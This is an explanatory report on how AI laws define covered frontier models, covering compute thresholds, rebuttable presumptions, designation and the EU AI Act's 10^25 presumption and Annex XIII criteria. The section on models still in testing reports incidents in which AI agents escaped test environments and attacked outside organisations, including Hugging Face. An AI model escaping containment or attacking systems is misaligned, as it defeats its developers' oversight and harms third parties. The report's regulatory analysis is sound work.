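# How laws decide which frontier AI models and developers are covered: thresholds, rebuttable presumptions and designation

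## How a law decides which AI models and firms it covers

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2023, the European Union, the US federal government and several US states have adopted or debated rules that give the developers of these models special duties, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents. Few of the drafters want those duties to fall on every company that trains a model, so each law needs a test to determine which models and firms it applies to. These are called covered models and covered developers.

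The word "frontier" does not settle which models a law covers, because it has two meanings, as Toner and Fist noted in their write-up of workshops that two Washington think tanks held on the question. It can refer to models at or beyond the current cutting edge, in which case older models drop out of the category as the field advances. Or it can refer to any model above a certain level of riskiness, in which case the category gradually fills with models far behind the state of the art. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the research institute LawAI, lists some of the problems that arise when a legislature leaves the definition unclear: some firms comply needlessly out of caution, others break the law by mistake and are penalized, and lawsuits arise over whom the law covers.

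Most existing tests measure the model by the computation used to develop it, the money it cost, or its results in evaluations (a capability test). An entity-based test measures the firm, for example by its revenue or research spending. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed this approach by analogy with financial services and insurance.

### Proxies and their two errors

Legislators care about the risk of grave harm, but nobody can measure that risk directly, so they use a proxy, which is a feature that officials can measure and that tends to accompany the risk. A proxy can be over-inclusive, covering models or firms that do not pose the risk, or under-inclusive, missing some that do.

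In an article on what it calls the governance misspecification problem, LawAI illustrates both errors with the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's imaginary rule banning vehicles from a park. If the rule is meant only to protect visitors from diesel fumes, it is over-inclusive, because it also bans vehicles that emit none. If it is meant to stop loud music, it is under-inclusive, because most loudspeakers are not attached to a vehicle.

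Some error in a rule is usually worth accepting if the rule is easy to follow and enforce. The article uses legal theorist Frederick Schauer's comparison of "Speed Limit 55" with "drive safely". Some drivers are safe above 55 miles an hour and some are dangerous below it, but everyone can obey the number and the police can enforce it. The error becomes a problem when someone has a reason to look for cases the rule misses. After the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit, the Soviet Union developed missiles that did not violate the treaty because they left their orbital path before completing a full circle and so were never "in orbit".

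The usual proxy for AI is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations* warns that definitions built from nested proxies are especially likely to stop serving their purpose, and that this can happen simply because time passes. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Commercial computers soon passed the threshold, which made the definition over-inclusive. The Clinton administration had to revise the figure repeatedly, and the measure eventually became obsolete. With AI models the bigger worry is under-inclusion, because better training methods let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute.

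### Four devices

Legislators have four basic devices for drawing the line, and most real laws combine them.

A fixed threshold is a number that alone determines whether the law applies, such as the 10^26 operations of training compute in some US state laws. No authority has to decide in advance that a developer is covered. The developer calculates its own compute, and in a later dispute the enforcing agency has to prove only that the total exceeded the threshold. Because a developer can estimate compute before a training run begins, it can learn whether it will be covered while it can still change its plans. This also helps a developer that wants to stay just below the threshold. Toner and Fist point to the US requirement that financial institutions report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones.

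A threshold's effect depends on how it fits with the rest of the definition. If exceeding the number is sufficient but not necessary, the law can still cover a smaller model on other grounds. If the law requires high compute *and* high revenue, it doesn't cover a firm with low revenue, however much compute its model used. The number also has to be kept current. A legislature can authorise an agency to update it, although in the United States the ordinary notice-and-comment process for agency rules takes from several months to several years. The Center for Data Innovation argues for a definition that evolves with capabilities and efficiency, citing the EU AI Act's reference to "the most advanced models" as an example. Such a definition goes out of date more slowly than a number, but a developer has to know how capable its competitors' models are to work out whether it is covered.

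A rebuttable presumption also starts from a trigger, often a number, but the trigger is only evidence of a further fact, which the law treats as proved unless the affected party shows otherwise. In the EU AI Act, the trigger is training compute above 10^25 operations, and the presumed fact is that the model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The authority needs to establish only the trigger. The developer has to contest the presumed fact, and the authority or a court decides whether it has succeeded. A developer can therefore know before training that the presumption will apply, but not whether it could rebut it, because the best evidence, the model's measured capabilities, generally does not exist until training is over.

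Designation is a decision by an authority that a particular model or firm is covered. The statute lists the criteria, and the authority bears the burden of proof. It collects and weighs evidence on the criteria and gives its reasons, which the firm can usually challenge in court. Toner and Fist's workshops produced some possible criteria: results on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), the money or energy used in development, and how far a model has become integrated into society. A developer can guess its status from the criteria but doesn't know it until the authority decides, and by then a dangerous model may have been in use for months.

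An open-ended standard describes what a law covers in general terms, without a number, a list or a prior decision. Toner and Fist cite a 2023 proposal by Anderljung and colleagues, which defines frontier models as highly capable ones that there is good reason to believe could have dangerous capabilities. Under a law worded like that, each developer has to judge whether its model fits the description, with only its lawyers' opinion to rely on until a court rules. If the enforcing agency disagrees with the developer, it has to prove its case, normally after the developer has acted, and the court decides what "good reason to believe" meant.

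Toner and Fist reduce combining criteria to a choice between two approaches. Drafters can start with a narrow definition, such as a very high compute threshold, and use extra criteria to cover more models, or they can start with a broad definition and give companies ways to exempt themselves. In practice, the authority has to find the models that a narrow definition wrongly leaves out, whereas developers have to make the case for their own exemption from a broad one.

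### What a developer must do to rebut a presumption

The strength of a presumption depends on the distinction between two burdens. New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* explains that the phrase "burden of proof" covers both. The burden of producing evidence is the duty to put forward enough material for the question to be worth deciding. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the decision-maker is still undecided after hearing everything. A Minnesota court rule, *Presumptions in General in Civil Actions and Proceedings*, calls the burden of persuasion "the risk of nonpersuasion".

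In US federal civil cases, a presumption normally shifts only the burden of producing evidence. Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence leaves the burden of persuasion on the party who had it originally. Idaho's version, *Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, requires enough evidence for reasonable minds to conclude that the presumed fact does not exist. If a party offers less, the court treats the presumed fact as proved. Lawmakers can also let a presumption shift the burden of proof itself, and Hawaii's *Presumptions in civil proceedings* provides for both kinds.

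Suppose a law presumes that any model above a compute threshold is highly capable. The developer submits benchmark results that put its model well behind the leading models, the agency submits results that put it close to them, and the judge finds the two sets equally convincing. If the presumption shifts only the burden of producing evidence, the developer has met that burden, and the agency loses because it has not persuaded the judge. If the presumption also shifts the burden of persuasion, the developer loses on the same evidence. Benchmarks for general-purpose models are hard to design and easy to dispute, so evenly balanced cases are a real possibility. The federal rule on presumptions applies unless a statute provides otherwise, so Congress can specify the burden in an AI law. If the law says only "unless the developer demonstrates otherwise", courts will have to decide which burden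 the developer bears.

### When a precise rule costs less than a standard

The choice between fixed thresholds, which seem better for developers, and open-ended standards, which seem better for regulators, also affects the total cost of running the law. In the classic economic analysis, *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow distinguishes rules, such as fixed thresholds, from standards by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while courts or agencies give a standard its content afterwards.

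A rule, such as a compute threshold, costs more to write than a standard, such as "models that pose a serious risk", because somebody has to study the problem and settle on the answer in advance. But a standard costs more to apply, because everyone subject to it has to pay for advice on what it probably means, and every court that applies it has to work out the answer. Rules therefore tend to cost less overall when the same question comes up often, since the cost of the initial study is spread over many cases. Suppose, using invented figures, that setting a sound compute threshold costs $5 million more than writing the standard, and that each decision under the standard costs $200,000 more in advice and litigation. The threshold becomes cheaper after 25 decisions.

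Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a law when they can easily find out what it requires. A standard is of little help if developers cannot predict how a court will interpret it, even if it describes the ideal outcome better than any number could.

Kaplow argues that people who criticize rules as over- and under-inclusive are partly objecting to their simplicity, because they tend to compare a simple rule with a complicated standard. Lawmakers could write a rule with as many factors as a court would consider, if they were willing to pay for the research and developers could follow the result.

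It is unclear whether a precise threshold or case-by-case decisions would suit frontier AI better. Few companies train models near the leading edge, so the question of whether a model is covered arises rarely compared with questions in, say, traffic law. That favours deciding case by case. So does the speed at which the technology changes, because an expensive study used to set a precise threshold may go out of date before it has informed the 25 decisions needed to justify its cost. But a single training run can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and a developer has to commit the money before anyone can test the model. Knowing early whether the law will cover the model is therefore very valuable to the developer, which favours a threshold set in advance.

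### Estimating training compute

Training compute is normally counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. One can estimate a model's training compute from N, its number of parameters, and D, the number of tokens in its training data. Parameters are the values that training sets, and tokens are words or fragments of words.

For each token, the model first makes a prediction. This takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The training program then works backwards to find how each parameter should change to improve the prediction, which takes about four more. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

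C = 6ND

Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters, called the active parameters. For these models, N counts only the active parameters.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. All 405 billion of the model's parameters are active, so its estimated training compute is 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the 10^25 threshold and about 38% of the 10^26 threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to Kili Technology. The same formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the lower threshold and 3% of the higher one.

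DeepSeek's newer open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, falls just below the 10^25 threshold. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives V4-Pro 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, which works out at 9.7 × 10^24 operations, 3% short. Training on about another trillion tokens would have made up the difference. (Using all 1.6 trillion of its parameters by mistake would give 3.2 × 10^26, above both thresholds.) DeepSeek estimates that the model's reasoning trails the leading closed models by roughly three to six months.

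Other open-weight models are easier to classify. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 13 billion active parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Kimi K3 is much larger. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released it in July 2026, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. With 104 billion active parameters, it would reach 10^25 FLOP after training on about 16 trillion tokens, less than half the number DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

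A 3% margin is much smaller than the error in the estimate. The formula leaves out some operations, notably part of the work of relating distant tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. It also covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large amount of data. After pretraining V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then merged their skills into a single model by distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of others. Whether V4-Pro is above 10^25 operations may well depend on how much of this later work a law counts. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) raises a more basic doubt about counting training operations, because AI companies now also improve their models by letting them reason for longer when answering a question, which no such count captures.

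### One developer under each device

Larkmoor, an invented company, has trained a model with 150 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens, so its training compute is about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The training run cost $60 million. Larkmoor spends $400 million a year on research and has annual revenue of $300 million.

Larkmoor knew before training began that a fixed threshold of 10^25 operations would cover its model. It could have stayed below the threshold by stopping at 11 trillion tokens, but the model would have been weaker. The model is well below a threshold of 10^26 operations, and it also falls below a threshold of $100 million in training cost. A threshold of $250 million in yearly research spending covers the firm. If the law uses only revenue, with a threshold of $500 million, Larkmoor is not covered this year, but one large contract could change that next year even if the model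 stays the same.

If the 10^25 figure were instead a rebuttable presumption, Larkmoor would start out covered but could file test results showing that its model performs like the best models of eighteen months ago. The agency might reply that the model is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. If the evidence were evenly balanced, Larkmoor would remain covered only if the presumption had shifted the burden of persuasion to it, rather than just the burden of producing evidence.

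If the law works by designation, Larkmoor has no obligations under it on the day of release. Eight months later the model has 30 million users, and the authority designates it after considering user numbers and the security results. Larkmoor can challenge the decision in court, but the decision at least gives it a date and a list of reasons.

Suppose a law uses an open-ended standard, covering "models that pose a serious risk to public safety". Larkmoor, a hypothetical developer, asks its lawyers whether its model is covered. They think it probably isn't, so Larkmoor publishes no safety plan. Two years later, criminals use the model to attack a hospital network, and the agency sues. The court holds that the model has met the standard since its release, which means Larkmoor has been breaking the law the whole time.

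## The EU AI Act: the 10^25 presumption and its rebuttal

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets two levels of duty for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the Act, a model's provider is the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. Most providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model counts as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. The 10^25 threshold is meant to identify the models that carry these heavier duties.

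The 10^25 threshold dates from the end of the negotiations on the Act, in late 2023. The European Commission's first draft, of April 2021, had no special rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 for duties on all "foundation models", but that November France, Germany and Italy argued for leaving these models to codes of conduct. The compromise of December 2023 put light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on the most capable. The negotiators set the threshold for the heavier duties at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in President Biden's October executive order. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then the leading model, at about 2 × 10^25, so the threshold covered GPT-4 and very few other models.

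### How 10^25 operations leads to a classification

The classification depends on two definitions. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", for instance through products that other companies build on the model.

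Article 51 gives two ways for a model to enter the class, according to the European Commission's official *Article 51* page, which shows the text as amended up to July 2026. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks. Under Article 51(1)(b), it qualifies if the Commission designates it using criteria in an annex to the Act. Under Article 51(2), a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, without needing a benchmark first.

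A model trained with less compute than the threshold can still have high-impact capabilities, but the Commission then cannot rely on the presumption. That could matter for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which falls just short of the threshold but is only months behind the leading models.

The model also has to be general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test: more than 10^23 operations, plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. Narrow models are an exception, so a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even at 10^24 operations. According to *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions, an earlier draft treated the test as a rebuttable presumption. The final version makes it only an "indicative criterion", so exceeding 10^23 operations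 does not create a legal presumption. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Notifying before training ends

*Article 52* requires a provider whose model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(a) to tell the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks". The two weeks run from when the model meets the condition or, if sooner, from when "it becomes known that it will be met".

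The two-week notification period usually starts before a model's training compute reaches 10^25 floating-point operations, because companies plan large training runs and reserve the computers well in advance. The European Commission therefore expects a provider to estimate its total compute before the large pretraining run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two weeks start then. If it is below, the provider has to keep tracking its compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, since later training can push the total above the threshold. The notification must state the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and explain how the provider arrived at it. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can fine it and designate the model anyway.

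### Two things to contest

With its notification, the provider may argue that the heavier duties should not apply to its model, either because the model lacks high-impact capabilities or because it has them but poses no systemic risk.

Article 52(2) lets a provider argue that "exceptionally, although it meets that requirement", its model presents no systemic risks "due to its specific characteristics". Read literally, the provision assumes that the model has high-impact capabilities and lets the provider dispute only whether it presents systemic risks. Neither Article 51 nor Article 52 has a separate clause on how to rebut the presumption that a model has those capabilities.

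The European Commission interprets Article 52(2) using the Act's definition of systemic risk. Because the definition makes systemic risks specific to high-impact capabilities, a model without those capabilities cannot pose them. A provider can therefore satisfy Article 52(2) by showing that its model is less capable than the leading ones. This argument suits a company that used a lot of compute to train a mediocre model.

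To rebut the presumption, a company with one of the best models in the world has to argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission accepts that this could be true, but it does not count mitigations, whether in place or planned, because in its view the model still poses the risks and the provider is only managing them.

It is unclear what would rebut the presumption. Article 3(65) leaves some room for argument because it requires both a significant impact on the EU market and a way for the risk to spread. A company that licenses a very capable model only to three research hospitals could argue that the model has almost no reach and no route into other companies' products. The Commission could answer that the restrictive licence is a mitigation, and that the company could drop it the next year.

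### Whether capability alone is enough

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that, to be classified as systemically risky, a model must have high-impact capabilities *and* exhibit systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. They concede that Article 51(1) seems at first glance to make high-impact capabilities sufficient, since a model need only meet "any of" the listed conditions. But on that reading, all of the most advanced models would count as systemically risky, even one with near-perfect guardrails that posed no such risk.

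The text only partly supports this. Article 52(2) lets the provider of a model that has the capabilities argue that the model poses no systemic risk, which would be pointless if capability always settled the matter. But the same paragraph treats such cases as exceptional and leaves it to the provider to make the argument. Article 52(3) requires the Commission to reject the arguments if they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider "was not able to demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk. Together, these provisions seem to make capability enough to classify a model, with the absence of systemic risk as a defence.

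If systemic risk were an element of the classification, the Commission would arguably have to prove it for each model. If its absence is a defence, a provider that doesn't raise that defence stays in the class. The guardrails example also fails under the guidelines, which treat guardrails as mitigations.

Hacker and colleagues argue that, on a strict reading of "specific", hardly any category of risk is specific to the most advanced models, because older models can also help someone plan a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They reluctantly settle on a reading in which a risk is systemic if the most advanced models significantly increase it. A provider could then defend a leading model by showing that it adds little to the dangers weaker models already pose, though this would be difficult to show for a model that leads in general ability.

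They would have preferred a broader Act. They call tying systemic risk to the leading models a conceptual error, because less advanced models also do serious harm at scale, such as image models that people use to make fake nudes. A legislature may have good reasons to confine heavy duties to a few models, including sparing small firms and concentrating enforcement, but they think it should state those limits openly in the law rather than imply that other models pose no systemic risk.

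### Evidence, burden and duties in the meantime

A provider that disputes its model's presumed capabilities will mostly rely on benchmark results. If training has not finished, the European Commission accepts forecasts, for example from scaling analyses. For these, a developer typically trains small versions of a model, measures how their scores rise with compute and extrapolates to the full-sized model. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that bears on capability, such as the architecture, the number of parameters, the training data and techniques, and the tools the model is likely to use. It weighs all this against the compute, including how far the total exceeds 10^25.

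The standard is demanding because the provider's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, a word also used in the EU's rules for large digital platforms. The guidelines give the provider the burden of "adducing evidence", which on its own sounds like the lighter burden of producing evidence. But under Article 52(3), the arguments fail if the provider could not "demonstrate" its point, which is closer to a burden of persuasion. The provider therefore probably loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

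The law firm DLA Piper describes the criteria for rebuttal as qualitative and discretionary. It also says rebuttal may be difficult in practice because a provider may have to show that various emergent properties have not appeared in the model and will not appear. A benchmark can show that a model fails at the tasks it contains, but it is much weaker evidence about abilities nobody has thought to test.

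If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it has to send the provider a draft decision, hear its reply and give it access to the file. It must give reasons whether it accepts or rejects them. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and the provider's duties continue while it waits. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, whereas if it accepts them, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision. A provider that skips the duties because it expects to win therefore takes a risk, since it owes them for the period before the decision even if the Commission accepts its arguments.

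Even after the Commission accepts a provider's rebuttal, the provider must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if the information the provider gave turns out to be substantially wrong or incomplete. The Commission may then reverse its decision, and it can also designate the model later on other grounds.

### A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations

On 1 October 2026, Pellworth, a hypothetical company, commits to training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens. Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × active parameters × tokens, which here gives 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12), or about 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about twice the threshold and close to outside estimates from 2023 of GPT-4's training compute.

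Pellworth has until 15 October to notify the Commission. With its notification, it includes a forecast, based on ten small training runs, that the model will score 55% on a set of hard science and programming problems. The best public models score 90%. Pellworth adds that the leading developers probably used about fifty times as much compute.

Pellworth ought to succeed on these figures. Its total compute is only a small multiple of the threshold, and if the leading models took fifty times as much, its compute is poor evidence that the model belongs among them. The 35-point gap helps even more, but it is only a prediction, which is the weak point in Pellworth's case. The Commission might doubt the prediction, or it might find that the small versions were unusually good at one thing, such as finding flaws in software, and expect the full model to come close to the leaders there.

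Suppose the Commission accepts Pellworth's arguments in January 2027, but the model scores 82% when training ends in March. Pellworth has to notify the Commission again because the acceptance rested on a wrong forecast, and the Commission may put the model back in the class. Now suppose the forecast is right, but Pellworth releases the model in April and the Commission does not decide until June. Pellworth has to carry out the full set of duties from April to June, even though the Commission eventually agrees that they should not apply to the model.

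### Whether rebuttal gets easier as the frontier moves

A model like Pellworth's would have been at the frontier in 2023. Since the legal comparison is with the most advanced models, a fixed amount of compute should become weaker evidence of high-impact capabilities every year. The European Commission expects the level of capability that counts as high-impact to change over time. If the threshold stays at 10^25 while the best models improve, more providers will cross it without coming near the leaders, and they should find the presumption easier to rebut.

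This mainly helps new models. The Commission looks at whether a model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification", and under Article 52(2) the provider presents its arguments with the notification. To rebut the presumption, Pellworth's model has to compare poorly with the leading models of October 2026. Models that rivals release between then and April don't count.

A provider is in a worse position if its model was among the best when it notified the Commission but has since fallen behind. Article 52(5) lets providers ask for a reassessment only if the Commission designated the model under Article 52(4). The guidelines describe no such request for a model that entered the class by crossing 10^25. Whatever the procedure, its provider could still argue that the model no longer meets Article 51(1)(a) because it lacks high-impact capabilities, but that argument would be untested.

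Hacker and colleagues worry about the opposite outcome, in which older models drop out of the class as better ones appear, although their risks and uses have not changed. They add that if progress plateaued, it would become unclear which models count as the most advanced. Comparing models at the time of notification makes it harder for existing models to drop out, but a company could still release a model in 2027 that is as capable and dangerous as one the Act covered in 2025, and rebut the presumption because other models have advanced since then. This follows from defining the frontier by the most advanced models of the day rather than by a level of risk.

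Outsiders may not find out when a provider tries to rebut the presumption. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. It does not require the Commission to publish providers' arguments or its decisions on them. If a very large model were missing from the list, readers could not tell from the list alone whether its provider had successfully rebutted the presumption, was keeping the model off the EU market or had never notified the Commission.

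### Models still in testing

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine providers until 2 August 2026, as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover. Almost immediately after gaining these powers, the Commission faced a dispute about whether the Act covers a model before its release.

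Two incidents that summer led the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, to send OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. OpenAI disclosed in July that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The AI Office sent the requests after finding the documents that both companies volunteered insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the story.

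The Act's text gives the companies a strong initial case. Article 2(8), as quoted by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, excludes research, testing and development on models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) has a similar exception for models in research and development before they reach the market. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a public guide to the Act, also says that research, development and prototyping before release are not subject to it. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, also thinks the breach probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules.

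An unnamed Commission official told Euronews, as Bot Mutiny also relays, that the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

This makes sense as policy but fits the text poorly. Article 2(8) depends on whether a company has released the model or put it into service, not on what happens during a test. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. An agent that breaks into another company's servers may well affect the EU market, but its developer has not supplied it to anyone.

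The Commission has a better argument for any model that was already on sale. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident involved its recently launched GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model, DW reported. The Digital SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, stresses in *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* that Sol had been released in Europe and that OpenAI already had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. But OpenAI also said that an internal model it had never released was chiefly responsible, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, so the Commission might have a case only about Sol.

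The European Commission's guidelines could extend its reach to some unreleased models. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from the same large pretraining run as a single model. That model's lifecycle begins when the run starts, and the provider must assess its systemic risks throughout. If an unreleased model shares its pretraining run with one already on the market, the Commission could argue that the two are the same model, so the unreleased one is on the market too. This argument would fail for a model from a new pretraining run.

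Companies also use unreleased models internally, for example to write code. Apollo Research reads the exemption in Article 2(8) as covering only the period before any deployment, internal or external, so internal use could bring a model under the Act. It acknowledges that this is uncertain for general-purpose models, because the provision on who is covered mentions placing them on the market but not putting them into service.

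Scannell's "very clearly" is also too strong, because a provider may have to notify the Commission before training ends, when the model cannot yet be on the market. The Act therefore imposes at least one duty during development. Orrick notes that the guidelines explicitly cover early notification but offer little explanation of how the other duties apply before release, although the Commission had indicated that the AI Office would clarify this.

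Early notification could be a narrow exception, with the other duties applying only from release. The Commission would then learn about a powerful model months before release, but its provider would not have to assess the model's risks until then. Alternatively, the other duties could also apply from the start of pretraining, as the guidelines' account of a model's lifecycle suggests. Article 2(8) would then exempt very little of what a frontier developer does. The plain wording of Article 2(8) favours the first reading, at least for a model that never reaches the market.

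The Commission may soon have to take a position. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the research exemption. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

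## The EU AI Act: designation by the Commission

The presumption does not cover capable models trained with slightly less than 10^25 operations, such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Article 51(1)(b) lets the European Commission designate a general-purpose model that has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of models with high-impact capabilities. The provider has the same heavier duties as the provider of a model that crossed the threshold.

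Under the text of the Act, a model below the threshold that has high-impact capabilities belongs to the class without any decision by the Commission. In its answers to frequent questions, however, the European Commission tells providers of models below 10^25 that it does not expect them to notify it, or to carry out the safety and security duties, unless it has designated their model. A small developer therefore does not have to compare its model with everyone else's, but the Commission has to find the models that the threshold misses.

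### How a designation starts

Article 52 gives the Commission two powers to designate models. Article 52(1) covers models that present systemic risks but whose providers have not notified the Commission. *Recital 113*, on the site of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, extends this to models that nobody had previously known to meet the requirements. The relevant power for a model like V4-Pro is Article 52(4), which the Commission can use on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. The panel had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

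Under the implementing regulation reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a majority of the panel's members, at least 31 of 60, must vote for an alert. The text on ai-act-law.eu requires the panel to give its reasons, describe the facts and name a contact at the provider. After informing the board on which the member states sit, the AI Office can demand documents or evaluate the model, but it does not have to designate it.

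According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel can send an alert if it suspects either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that a model meets the conditions in Article 51. Article 52(4) refers only to the first ground, even though the second seems like the obvious basis for a designation. This probably makes little difference, because the Commission can treat an alert on the second ground as information and designate the model on its own initiative.

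Getting evidence may be a bigger problem. Providers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documentation, including details of training compute, and give it to the AI Office on request. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk, which is what the AI Office would be trying to find out. Some, such as DeepSeek, publish detailed technical reports anyway. For the others, the AI Office would have to use its investigative powers or rely on its whistleblower tool and its complaints channel for companies that build on other firms' models.

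### The seven criteria in Annex XIII

When the Commission designates a model under Article 52(4), it must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII. Recital 111 calls for "an overall assessment" of these criteria, so a model can fall short on several and still be designated.

The first three criteria concern what went into the model: (a) the number of parameters, (b the quality or size of the data set, and (c) the training compute, for which the Commission can substitute estimates of cost, time or energy. A model that scores high on the first two will nearly always score high on the third. V4-Pro would score high on all three.

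Criterion (d) is the kind of input and output the model handles, such as text, images or "biological sequences". It also refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for each kind, which suggests that the Commission could compare a video model with other video models rather than with the best chatbots.

Under criterion (e), the Commission uses benchmarks and evaluations to consider how many tasks a model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous and scalable it is, and which tools it can use. The Commission says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. A fairly small model that works unsupervised for hours and operates other software could therefore be designated for abilities not reflected in its training compute.

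The last two criteria concern use. Criterion (f) is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach. The Act presumes such an impact once the provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. Criterion (g) is the number of registered end-users, for which the Act sets no threshold.

When a model passes 10,000 registered business users, the Commission no longer has to prove one of the seven criteria. Unlike with 10^25, the provider does not have to notify anyone, and the model does not enter the class. This limited effect is fitting, because 10,000 is a low number in a market with more than 30 million businesses. The figure is also a crude measure, since a freelance translator and a bank with 50,000 employees each count as one business user. For an open-weight model, the number of registered users may have little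 to do with the number of actual users, because people can run their own copies privately.

### Reach as a reason to designate

The Commission's Joint Research Centre published an outside study of how to measure reach more carefully. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model. Someone who types a question into a chatbot counts, but someone who reads an AI-written article does not, because otherwise nearly every internet user would count towards every major model's reach.

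Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned with bias. If a model slightly favours one side of a political question, the effect of a single conversation is small, but across millions of conversations it could shift public opinion. A model does not have to be especially capable to do this. They think such harms are less severe than the catastrophes people fear from frontier models, but "almost certainly materialising right now".

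Under their proposal, every company that offers models to more than a minimum number of users would tell the authority each month how many people use each model. A person would count as a user after making more than a set number of requests that month through an app, a website or an API (a connection that lets other software use the model). Counting only API customers would miss most users, because one customer may run an app with two million users, so the company behind the app would report its users too. The authority would add up the reports for each model. The researchers expect the reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users, which would require hundreds of companies to report, and suggest that reach might count towards systemic risk only when a model has millions of users. They reject surveys, because people rarely know which version of a model they are using, and public signals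 such as downloads, which are a poor guide to use.

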